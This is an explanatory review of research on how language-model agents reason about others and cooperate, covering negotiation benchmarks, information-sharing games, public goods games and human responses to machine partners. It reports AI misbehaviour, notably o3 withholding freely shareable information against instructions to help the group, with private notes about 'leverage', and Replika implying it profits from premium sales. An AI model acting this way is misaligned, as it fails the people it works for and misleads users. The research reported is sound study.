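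By contrast, the distilled DeepSeek model, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, played almost perfectly but made poor predictions. The predictions a model gives when asked may therefore not be what guides its play. The model's success did not hold up against a partner that responded to its moves in the style of tit-for-tat, where its regret rose to 0.91.

These models are old, and reasoning training evidently solved the easiest version of the problem. The distinction still matters for newer models, which do well on many literal tests. *Social-R1* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 correctly answered 87% of questions about people's intentions and 93% of those about their beliefs, but only 63% of those about their knowledge.

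### Passing on what a teammate needs to know

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities on the same tasks. Teams of mostly two or three AI agents move objects around a simulated house. Each agent has private information, and can enter only some rooms and send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, but only another can reach that cabinet.

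The researchers describe what a task requires with a knowledge operator, K. If φ is the fact that a bowl is on the table,

K_b(φ)

means that agent b knows it, and

K_c(K_b(φ))

means that agent c knows that b knows it. An agent knows a fact if it has seen it or received it in a message. The team succeeds if every object ends up in the right state. At the end, the researchers also ask each agent about the others' knowledge, for example what state a teammate thinks the fridge is in.

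Agents could also fail because they are bad at navigating a house. The researchers therefore first gave every agent all the private information and kept only the tasks the agents could then complete.

Seven models answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on the hard set, but none completed any of its tasks reliably. This headline comparison mixes two standards, because the 45.0% is an average over single attempts, while a task counted as reliably completed only if a model succeeded in all three attempts. On single attempts, the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks. Under the stricter standard, they answered about 16% of the questions correctly and completed none of the tasks. The gap is large under either standard, but the 0% adds little evidence of it, since even the highest completion rate, 8.3%, would produce three successes in a row on only about one task in 1,750 if the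 attempts were independent.

These are the single-attempt averages for the four models with complete results:

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions right | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

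On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models scored higher than they did on the questions, and the four models averaged 28% on the tasks and 27% on the questions. The hard set is the only one where models generally did worse on the tasks than on the questions, and the way it was built probably contributed to this. A program wrote new tasks from examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that earlier models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. This process favored tasks on which models act badly, but it did not similarly favor questions they answer badly.

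The timing of the questions may also widen the gap, because an agent can learn something too late to use it. In one failed task, an agent knew the right cabinet but told its teammates only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. By the end, everyone could have answered a question about which cabinet was right.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In eight, an agent did its own part but never made sure that the teammate who needed the information had it. In another seven, an agent held back a fact until its partner had guessed wrong. These agents needed the habit of considering who needs a fact and telling them in time more than they needed a deeper theory of other minds.

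The other three models were Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2, whose missing attempts counted as failures. All seven are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which wrote programs that cooperated well with strangers in *OvercookedV2*. So the results describe the gap in early 2026.

*CoSToM* (Deng, 2026) traces which layers of a language model encode information about other people's mental states, then adjusts the activity in those layers to narrow the gap between what the model knows about people and how it acts. The abstract reports better social reasoning and dialogue. If changing how a model uses information it already has improves its behaviour, at least part of the original problem was that the model used that information poorly.

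### Reading the conversation or the person

In negotiations, the failure seems to start earlier. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents from two unnamed model families negotiate job offers and supply contracts. Each deal had five issues, and each side had a private table of the points it would earn for each possible outcome. On one issue both sides wanted the same outcome, so they only had to notice this to agree on it.

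The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but they missed the best outcome on the shared issue in 76.6% of the deals. A random choice among the deals acceptable to both sides would have missed it about as often. On average, the agents left 20.5% of the available joint value unclaimed.

The researchers then kept the transcripts fixed and asked a language model, in the role of each negotiator, what the other side cared about most. The model was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. They also asked it what the other side believed that negotiator's top priority was. Its answer matched the other side's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time.

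Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than they follow the preferences behind it. That is plausible, since two readers of the same transcript can draw the same wrong conclusion from it. But a single model answered all the questions for both sides, so some of the 72.5% may reflect its tendency to give similar answers. Using a different model for each side might produce a lower figure.

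Their test of projection is more convincing. They showed the model the same transcript twice and changed only its own private table of priorities. The model identified the other person's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched that person's, and 51.6% of the time when they were the reverse. It must therefore have partly filled gaps in the evidence with its own preferences. Rewriting the other side's messages in a firmer or softer tone made a difference of only 5.3 points.

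An assistant with no stake of its own may be less prone to this error, but a benchmark whose characters want similar things would still overstate how well the assistant understands them.

Li and colleagues found that agents that understood each other better did not always reach better deals. They split the negotiations by how accurately the agents had read each other. The more accurate half got the best outcome on the shared issue in 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8% for the less accurate half, but the two halves wasted almost the same share of the total value (20.0% and 21.3%). These agents therefore had trouble both reading the other side and using what they had read.

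### Hearing one side of the story

Giving advice about a user's colleague is a different problem, because the assistant never meets the colleague. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (November 2026) describes a test of this situation. One simulated character has a hidden motive and interacts with several others, including one who represents the user. The user then tells an assistant what happened, and the assistant has to work out the character's motive, which the researchers know because they assigned it.

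*AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main results for 12 unnamed language models. The models judged motives much less accurately from the user's account than from the events themselves, and a biased account made them even less accurate. They sometimes endorsed unfounded suspicions. Longer conversations gave the models a chance to ask questions but did not reliably help, because the models tended to stay consistent with what they had already told the user.

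A simple calculation shows how an assistant can go wrong here. Suppose a colleague is equally likely to be hostile or helpful. An insecure user would complain 80% of the time about a hostile colleague, but also 60% of the time about a helpful one. A complaint should then raise the probability of hostility only from 0.5 to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57

An assistant that trusts the user more, and assumes they would complain about a helpful colleague only 20% of the time, will estimate the probability that the colleague is unhelpful at 0.8. If the user then rephrases the complaint and the assistant counts it as new evidence, its estimate rises to 0.94.

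The assistant's advice might follow correctly from that estimate. The fault is in its model of the user, because it has to consider how this user would describe a well-meaning colleague.

### Help that costs nothing

A model may also understand what someone needs and not provide it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests this in a game that removes every obvious reason for refusing. Ten copies of a model play 20 rounds, each with two tasks at a time. Each task requires four pieces of information that other agents may hold. Agents can request and send information for free, and the sender keeps a copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, but an agent's own revenue comes only from its own tasks.

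The best strategy is to ask for everything you need, send everything that others ask for and hand in each task as soon as it is complete. A program that does this finishes 204 tasks. To find out why the models finished fewer, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system makes all the requests, what remains for the agents is mainly to share. When it fulfils all the requests, they only have to ask for the right pieces and hand in their work. These are the results as percentages of the 204 tasks:

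| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (tests sharing) | Sharing automated (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
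| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at getting its own work done. OpenAI's o3 could do the work almost perfectly when information arrived automatically, but it shared little. Consistent with this, 39.3% of its private notes mentioned withholding or leverage. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though the game had nothing to bargain for. These notes may be rationalisations rather than the actual reasons for o3's choices, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

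The method doesn't separate willingness from competence as cleanly as the column headings suggest. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 94.6% of the requests it received, yet its score fell sharply when the system made the requests. Unwillingness to share cannot explain both results. Automating the requests may have changed something else, perhaps by sending agents more requests than they could handle.

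The effects of the remedies also support a mixed explanation. When the sender received a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece sent, o3 went from about 34 completed tasks to 100, still less than half the maximum. Spelling out the best strategy in the instructions raised the total only to 63. GPT-5-mini completed more tasks with the instructions (about 157) than with the bonus (137). It may already have been disposed to help the group without working out that this meant answering every request.

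The researchers found no relation between these scores and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena (r = 0.16). With only eight models, this is weak evidence that capability and cooperation are unrelated, but it shows that a more capable model can be much less helpful than a weaker one. The experiment also fits the reward explanation for the kitchen agent and shows that an explicit instruction to help does not always make up for a missing reward.

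### Does reasoning make models less generous?

Helping others usually means giving something up, and several studies suggest that models that reason at length are less willing to do so. Most of these studies use a public goods game. Suppose four players have 100 points each and can put them in a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among the players, so each 100 points contributed returns only 50 to the contributor. If everyone contributes all their points, each player ends up with 200. A player who keeps the 100 while the others contribute ends up with 250.

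Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without explicit reasoning in a single round of this game:

| Models compared | Contributed without explicit reasoning | Contributed with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

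Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. The drop in contributing could come from that training or from the reasoning itself. Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to work through the decision in steps, without any retraining, and its rate of contributing fell from 96% to 33%. A large drop therefore doesn't require additional reinforcement learning.

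But the prompted steps may have pushed the model towards selfishness. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model whose steps include protecting its own interests will probably contribute less than one whose steps include considering the group. Claude's small drop also shows that extended reasoning doesn't always make a model selfish, and DeepSeek-V3 gave little even without it.

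*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each round, the agents received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and they could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3.

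The average contribution from o3-mini rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest of three levels to 11.1 and then 12.6. Its choices also became more extreme. At the highest level, it contributed at least 15 tokens about 66% of the time and no more than 5 about 30% of the time, whereas at the lowest level it almost always chose an amount in between.

Neither reasoning nor training alone is a sufficient explanation. Reasoning can reduce giving without further training, but its effect varies greatly between models, probably because developers trained them differently. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, both with and without written reasoning. They could also vary what the training rewards, since practice on solitary puzzles and practice on shared tasks might have quite different effects.

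It is also debatable whether keeping the tokens is a failure. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no goal, so a model could reasonably treat the tokens as a score to maximise. The agents that withheld free information in Yadav and colleagues' game had clear instructions to help the group, which makes their behaviour harder to excuse. Selfish play does reduce what the group earns, though. When Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions.

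### Generous with the user's money

An agent that acts for someone else can also have the opposite fault of being too accommodating. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange meetings and buy products for a user, dealing with another agent whose interests conflict with the user's. The agent is given the value the user places on each time slot, or the most the user would pay, at the start, so it doesn't have to infer the user's goal.

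The benchmark scores how much of the available value the agent secures. For a purchase this is

(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and scored each deal by how much of the range between the seller's lowest price and the buyer's highest price the buyer kept. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $80 scores 0.5 and a price of $98 scores 0.05. The models nearly always closed the deal, but in the marketplace all four scored at or near zero, so the user paid the most they were willing to, or close to it.

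A second measure compares each step with what a competent negotiator would do, such as checking the facts and making a counter-offer. GPT-4.1 scored badly on both measures in 95% of the marketplace tasks. The other three models followed a reasonable process but still got a poor price in about 90% of their tasks. They were evidently trying, so they probably misjudged how far the seller would lower the price or didn't hold out long enough. Telling GPT-5.4 to push for the best outcome raised its score by 0.12 for purchases and 0.21 for meetings, but the same instruction barely changed GPT-4.1's scores.

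The results for meetings were better but harder to interpret. Microsoft made the other person's preferences the reverse of the user's, so a score of 1 means the user got the best available slot and the other person got the worst. A human assistant who chose a time that suited both people fairly well would score about 0.5. Microsoft acknowledges that pressing too hard can damage a relationship and that a compromise is sometimes the right outcome, which the score doesn't reflect. The marketplace results are clearer evidence of failure, because few users would want an agent to pay the seller nearly the maximum.

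### Training a tougher delegate

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that developers train assistants to be open and agreeable, which suits a conversation with a user but also leads an agent to reveal the user's private information and concede at the first resistance. Their method, SocialRL, uses reinforcement learning to train a small, 4-billion-parameter model in six settings, including Microsoft's two.

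The training changed how the model bargained. As a buyer, it opened with an offer below its target price 78% of the time, up from 3%. A single model combining what it had learned in all six settings averaged 0.627, compared with 0.625 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GPT-5.1 and 0.613 for GPT-5.2. The differences are tiny, but the fact that a small model matched much larger ones suggests that their weakness as delegates comes more from training than from a lack of capacity.

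The researchers also tried having the model infer what the other party wanted, choose an action and then predict the response. This helped only when they trained the model on examples of it, much as training assistants to ask questions worked better than instructing them to. Training on the full reasoning also worked better than training on the actions alone. How well the model predicted the other party's next action was related to how well the negotiation went, but how well it inferred their preferences was not.

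That result fits the view that an agent's knowledge about others has to be connected to its behavior, and that training can make the connection. This connection does not make the agent considerate of the other person. A delegate that predicts a seller's next concession is using its understanding of the seller to benefit the buyer, as a good human negotiator would. In the crossing game, too, prompting an agent to predict the other player raised its own score more than the other player's.

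Practice in one game improved play in others with a similar structure. Practice in a broad game with several issues to negotiate helped in nearly all the settings, but practice in games that had little in common with the rest did not improve play elsewhere.

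## Evidence on what people want from a machine partner

Reciprocity depends on the person as well as the agent. People could dislike working with an agent that returns every favour, or enjoy an agent's help and give nothing back. Researchers have mostly studied these possibilities separately, by asking people which partner they prefer and by measuring how much they cooperate with a machine.

### High scores and unhappy players

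Hanabi is a demanding test of how well two players understand each other. They work together to build five coloured piles of cards in numerical order, for up to 25 points, but each can see the other's hand and not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint that identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints are limited, so players also have to work out why their partner chose the hint they did.

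In 2021, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. One agent, Other-Play, had learned by reinforcement learning to cooperate with partners it had never met. The other, SmartBot, followed rules written by a programmer. The scores did not differ significantly, but people strongly preferred SmartBot. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, while one player thought SmartBot was "dumb but workable". Experienced players rated the learned agent especially badly. One player totalled 70 points with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot, but still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the rating scale allowed.

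That result no longer holds for all learned agents. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight Hanabi agents with 241 people, each of whom played with two of them. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. In its simplest form, this method produces an agent that bases its moves on the facts of the game alone, without any conventions. More advanced versions produce agents that assume their partner plays this way. People may have liked these agents because there were no private conventions to learn.

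A team's score was a poor guide to how people rated the teamwork, even though players earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score. When an agent that moved at random was excluded, the correlation between score and rating was 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's scores with unfamiliar AI partners, which many studies of training partners rely on, did not correlate significantly with people's ratings.

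Obvious blunders seem to have mattered more. Players could press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the card was already known to be unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that an agent's rating falls by 9 points out of 35 for each additional percentage point of moves in which it discards a card known to be playable. But the agents differed by at most half a percentage point on this measure, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 4.5 points.

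Because Hanabi players share a single score, the ratings mainly reflect whether people could make sense of their partner, not what they thought of its motives.

### Partners who leave your coins alone

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, used the Coins game to test how people respond to a partner's motives. Players in this game can gain at each other's expense by taking coins of the other's colour. The researchers trained two selfish agents, with a social value orientation of 0°, and two prosocial agents, with an orientation of 45°. They disrupted half the moves of one agent of each type to make it look clumsy. A total of 501 people took part across three experiments.

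In the first two experiments, people played twelve one-minute games, rated each agent's warmth and competence, and said which of two agents they preferred. They rated the prosocial agents as warmer and the undisturbed ones as more competent. Each step up in perceived warmth multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 2.2 in the first experiment and 2.6 in the second. Each step up in perceived competence lowered the odds by about a fifth.

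The third experiment tested whether people would act on such preferences. After one game with a single agent, 301 people chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Perceived warmth again roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent, while perceived competence made no significant difference. The ratings also predicted these choices better than people's own scores did (measure of fit 0.24, compared with 0.10).

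McKee and colleagues were surprised that people disliked competence. People preferred a clumsy selfish agent to a skilful one, which could take more of their coins. But lost points cannot fully explain the dislike, because the effect of perceived competence remained after the researchers controlled for people's scores.

"Warmth" in this game meant leaving other people's coins alone, which is different from the friendly tone that can make a language model flatter its users. The prosocial agents' training gave equal weight to both players' points and did not reward them for returning favours. People could therefore like a partner that did not reciprocate. Some took advantage of the prosocial agents and felt guilty about it. One player said a "too nice" agent "made me feel bad".

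### Getting out of the way

A newer study tested several ways of being considerate. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, built a game in which a person and an agent chase moving targets worth up to 15 points each and add their points together. The person clicks on a target to pursue it, and it disappears when either player reaches it. The 287 participants each tried two of five agents, once with at most 5 targets on the screen and once with at most 15. All five agents used the same planning program, with different rules added by hand. These are the percentages of comparisons in which people chose each agent:

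| Agent | What it did | Few targets | Many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Ignored which target the person was pursuing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoided targets on the person's path | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Did the same, and kept to the other half of the screen | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Did the same as Omit, but paused before each new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Did the same as Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

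People rarely chose the Ignorant agent, although its teams scored highest when there were few targets. Teams with the Omit agent came a close second, and when there were many targets they scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than the Ignorant agent's teams. Consideration therefore reduced the team's score only slightly, if at all.

Mayer and colleagues searched the game records for patterns that would explain people's choices. People preferred agents whose individual score was close to their own, and minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also disliked agents that took targets they were already chasing. Neither player's score had a clear effect by itself. This is weaker evidence than the Hanabi result, because everyone received the same $5 however well the team did.

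The Bottom-Feeder's results suggest that people value a sacrifice only when it leaves them something they need. When there were few targets, the Bottom-Feeder left the person all the valuable ones and was the most popular agent. When there were many, both players had enough valuable targets, so the agent wasted time collecting low-value ones.

The program gave the considerate agents the target the person had clicked, so they did not have to infer it. The study shows that people like a partner that acts on their intentions, but not that an agent could infer those intentions. These agents also always gave way, whatever the person did. People's preferences so far support predictability and consideration, but they do not show that reciprocity is needed.

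### The machine penalty

People can like a machine and still treat it worse than they would a person. They tend to cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine, which is called the machine penalty. This also happens outside the laboratory, for example when drivers refuse to give way to autonomous vehicles at junctions where they would give way to a human driver.

Machines also behave differently from people, so a fair measurement has to separate the effect of a partner's behaviour from the effect of its label. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, similar to the earlier game. Participants played with a person or a bot, and the researchers told them either truthfully or falsely which it was. The bots were better than people at getting their partners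 to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot, so the label alone can reduce cooperation.

### Telling people the plan

Part of the difficulty is that people cannot tell what a silent machine is going to do. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms for repeated games and found that one called S++ performed best overall. It has a set of strategies, such as taking turns, demanding the larger share, or making the best response to the partner's habits. It also has an aspiration level, the payoff per round that it aims for, and normally considers only strategies that could reach that level. After following one strategy for m rounds, it updates the level:

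new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff over those rounds

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the level changes. Suppose the aspiration is 3, the algorithm earns only 1 per round, and λᵐ is 0.8. The level drops to 2.6, so a compromise worth 2.5 is still too low. After another such spell, the level drops to 2.28, and the compromise becomes an option.

S++ cooperated well with copies of itself, but when it was paired with people, both players cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with each other either. Crandall and colleagues therefore added cheap talk, which is non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The new algorithm, S#, uses phrases from a fixed list to signal its planned moves, and favours strategies that match its partner's latest proposal.

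In the final study, with 66 volunteers, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation both between two people and between a person and S#. Both kinds of pair cooperated about equally often. S# sent more threats and expressions of hatred than people did, and less praise, but it usually carried out the plans it announced, while many people broke their word. Two copies of S# cooperated more often than two people. The researchers estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as the copies if everyone had kept their promises and continued cooperating once cooperation was established.

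The experiment shows that a machine can play and communicate well enough to cooperate at human levels. But the screen hid each partner's identity, and many participants could not tell S# from a person, so the experiment does not test whether people would cooperate as much if they knew their partner was a machine.

### A robot that aimed too high

*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) tested S# as the controller of a robot called Tibor, so players could see that their partner was a machine. In the game, two players take turns picking from nine blocks with different cash values until each has three. A player whose blocks form a valid set, such as three of the same shape, earns the blocks' total value, and a player without a valid set loses money.

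The best fair arrangement is to alternate between rounds, with one player taking the valuable squares and the other the triangles. This is risky, because whoever gives up the squares first has to trust the other to do the same in the next round. It is safer for both players to take sets of moderate value every round. Pairs of people who could talk often alternated, and participants in that group earned $1.08 per round on average. Pairs who could not talk never alternated and mostly settled for the safer option, and participants in that group earned $0.67.

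S# starts with a high aspiration, so it rarely chooses the safe option at first. When the robot, Tibor, gave no signals, it and its human partners cooperated in about 25% of rounds. The rate more than doubled when Tibor announced its plans, expressed feelings through speech and a face on a screen, or did both. Announcing plans raised people's average earnings from $0.46 to $0.76 per round, and the robot's from $0.76 to $1.04.

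To see whether people were reacting to the robot or to its strategy, Whiting and colleagues had another ten people play with someone who secretly followed S#'s instructions and said nothing. These games went about as badly as those with the silent robot. Both players lost money in significantly more rounds than in games between two ordinary players. Cooperation was also lower, though not significantly (p = 0.087). Ten people are too few to rule out an effect of the partner's identity, but the result suggests that some of what looks like prejudice against machines is a reaction to how they play.

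S# could also be unfair. In 12 of the 22 games in which Tibor announced its plans, it proposed at least once that it should always get the squares. The human players made the same demand in only four of those games. Announcing a plan seems to help even when the plan is selfish, perhaps because the partner can then object to it.

### Fair, selfish and generous machines

Language models can negotiate in ordinary sentences instead of choosing from a list of phrases. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, used this ability in a prisoner's dilemma with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds, with a new partner every time, and the two exchanged messages before choosing. Some students played with other people and the rest with agents based on GPT-4. The researchers gave each agent one of three personas:

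- a selfish agent, concerned only with its own payoff
- a cooperative agent, which the paper's full title calls altruistic, intended to help its partner and maximise their joint payoff
- a fair agent, which balanced its own interests with the common interest but put slightly more weight on its own.

None of the instructions told an agent to cooperate, defect or keep its promises. In the main version, students knew whether their partners were people or machines. They cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people, but significantly less with cooperative agents, and even less with selfish ones.

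The cooperative agents kept their promises, and students rated them as more trustworthy and likable than people. These ratings did not stop students from defecting against them. Defecting is safe as well as profitable when a partner never refuses to cooperate. Students who played with cooperative agents also disagreed about whether others would exploit the agents or return their cooperation.

Students with fair agents expected more cooperation from the other participants than students in any other group did. This expectation was the factor most closely related to how much students cooperated, and there was a similar link in the University of Bonn's climate experiment. A fair agent may therefore work partly by convincing people that cooperating with it is normal.

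Some sign of the penalty remained even with fair agents. Students reached agreements with these agents more often than with other people, but also broke those agreements more often, so they still seem to have found it easier to break an agreement with a machine. The two differences were about the same size and may have cancelled out in the overall cooperation rate.

Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. This evidence does not justify designing an assistant that breaks promises. The researchers describe their findings as correlational, and the occasional promise-breakers were mostly the fair agents, which differed from the others in what they wrote as well as in reliability.

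It is also unclear whether people cooperated little with generous agents because the agents were machines. The main results were the same in a second version of the study, in which students knew only that each partner might be a person or a machine. No human partners were told to cooperate every time, so the study could not rule out that people treat anyone who always cooperates the same way.

Together with the Coins experiments, these results suggest that people can prefer a generous machine as a partner and still exploit it. Clear signals and fair conduct seem to matter more than generosity in getting people to cooperate in return. An agent may not need to return favours one by one, since the partners in this experiment never met again.

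### Who gets the money?

It is also less clear who benefits from a favour to a machine. In most laboratory games a human partner keeps what they win, but a machine has no use for money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed 160 experiments and found that in 132 of them, participants were not told what happened to the machine's winnings.

They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people in the United States. The decision-makers chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one better for themselves and the other more generous. In one version the partner was passive, and in another it had first made a move that either helped or hurt the decision-maker. The machine's moves imitated those of human players, so the main difference between the machine groups was who received its money:

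| Partner and recipient of the money | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| A person | 29.9% |
| A machine, with the money going to an uninvolved person | 24.3% |
| A machine, with the money going to its programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information about the money | 14.5% |
| A machine that keeps the money | 13.4% |
| A machine, with the money going to nobody | 9.4% |

Putting a machine between the giver and the recipient reduced generosity only slightly when a human still received the money, but generosity fell by more than half when no human did. This is sensible, since the money would then benefit no one.

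von Schenk and colleagues also estimated a weight, w, that people put on their partner's payoff:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

With a human partner, the weight w was about 0.35 when the decision-maker was ahead. It rose by a further 0.13 if the partner had just been kind and by 0.10 if the partner had been unkind. Someone with weight w will give up as much as w / (1 − w) pounds to give the partner one pound, so a person who was ahead would pay up to about 92 pence after a kind move and 82 pence after an unkind one. When a machine's winnings went to no human, all these weights were close to zero, and so was the amount people would pay.

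The researchers conclude that reciprocity disappears when no human benefits. Their figures suggest that it was weak even toward humans, because a kind human partner received only about 10 pence more than an unkind one. Most of what disappeared was a general concern for whoever would receive the money.

People who knew nothing about what happened to the machine's winnings behaved much as people did when the machine kept them. Afterwards, 41.9% of these players said they believed that nobody had received the money, compared with only 18.2% of people who read the same instructions but did not play. Players may have adopted the belief that made it easier to keep more for themselves. This could also explain some of the machine penalty in earlier experiments, because most of those experiments let participants assume that their selfishness would hurt nobody.

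An agent acting for someone could use this by saying whom it works for. People may be more willing to accommodate a scheduling assistant if they know that a colleague will get home earlier as a result. But the statement has to be true. When von Schenk and colleagues asked the companion chatbot Replika whether they should buy its premium version, it encouraged them to and indicated that it would benefit personally, though the money from such sales normally goes to the company that runs the chatbot.

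### Small stakes and short acquaintances

Most of these encounters lasted only minutes and had low stakes. Each game of Coins took one minute. In the experiment on machine payoffs, people earned £2.23 on average, and only one of their 30 choices counted towards payment. Even the players who sat across from Tibor had only 15 rounds to get to know it.

People could be less considerate of machines when the stakes are larger, since even a small cost made people less considerate of each other in Engel and Van Lange's experiment. Longer relationships could have the opposite effect, because they give people a selfish reason to keep the machine cooperative.

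The games also put people and machines in roughly equal roles, unlike most work with an assistant. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. Chen and Saxe found similar expectations about people of different rank. This one-sidedness may do no harm when an assistant books flights, because the assistant can serve someone well without getting anything back. It matters more for a driverless car that needs other drivers to let it through a busy junction.
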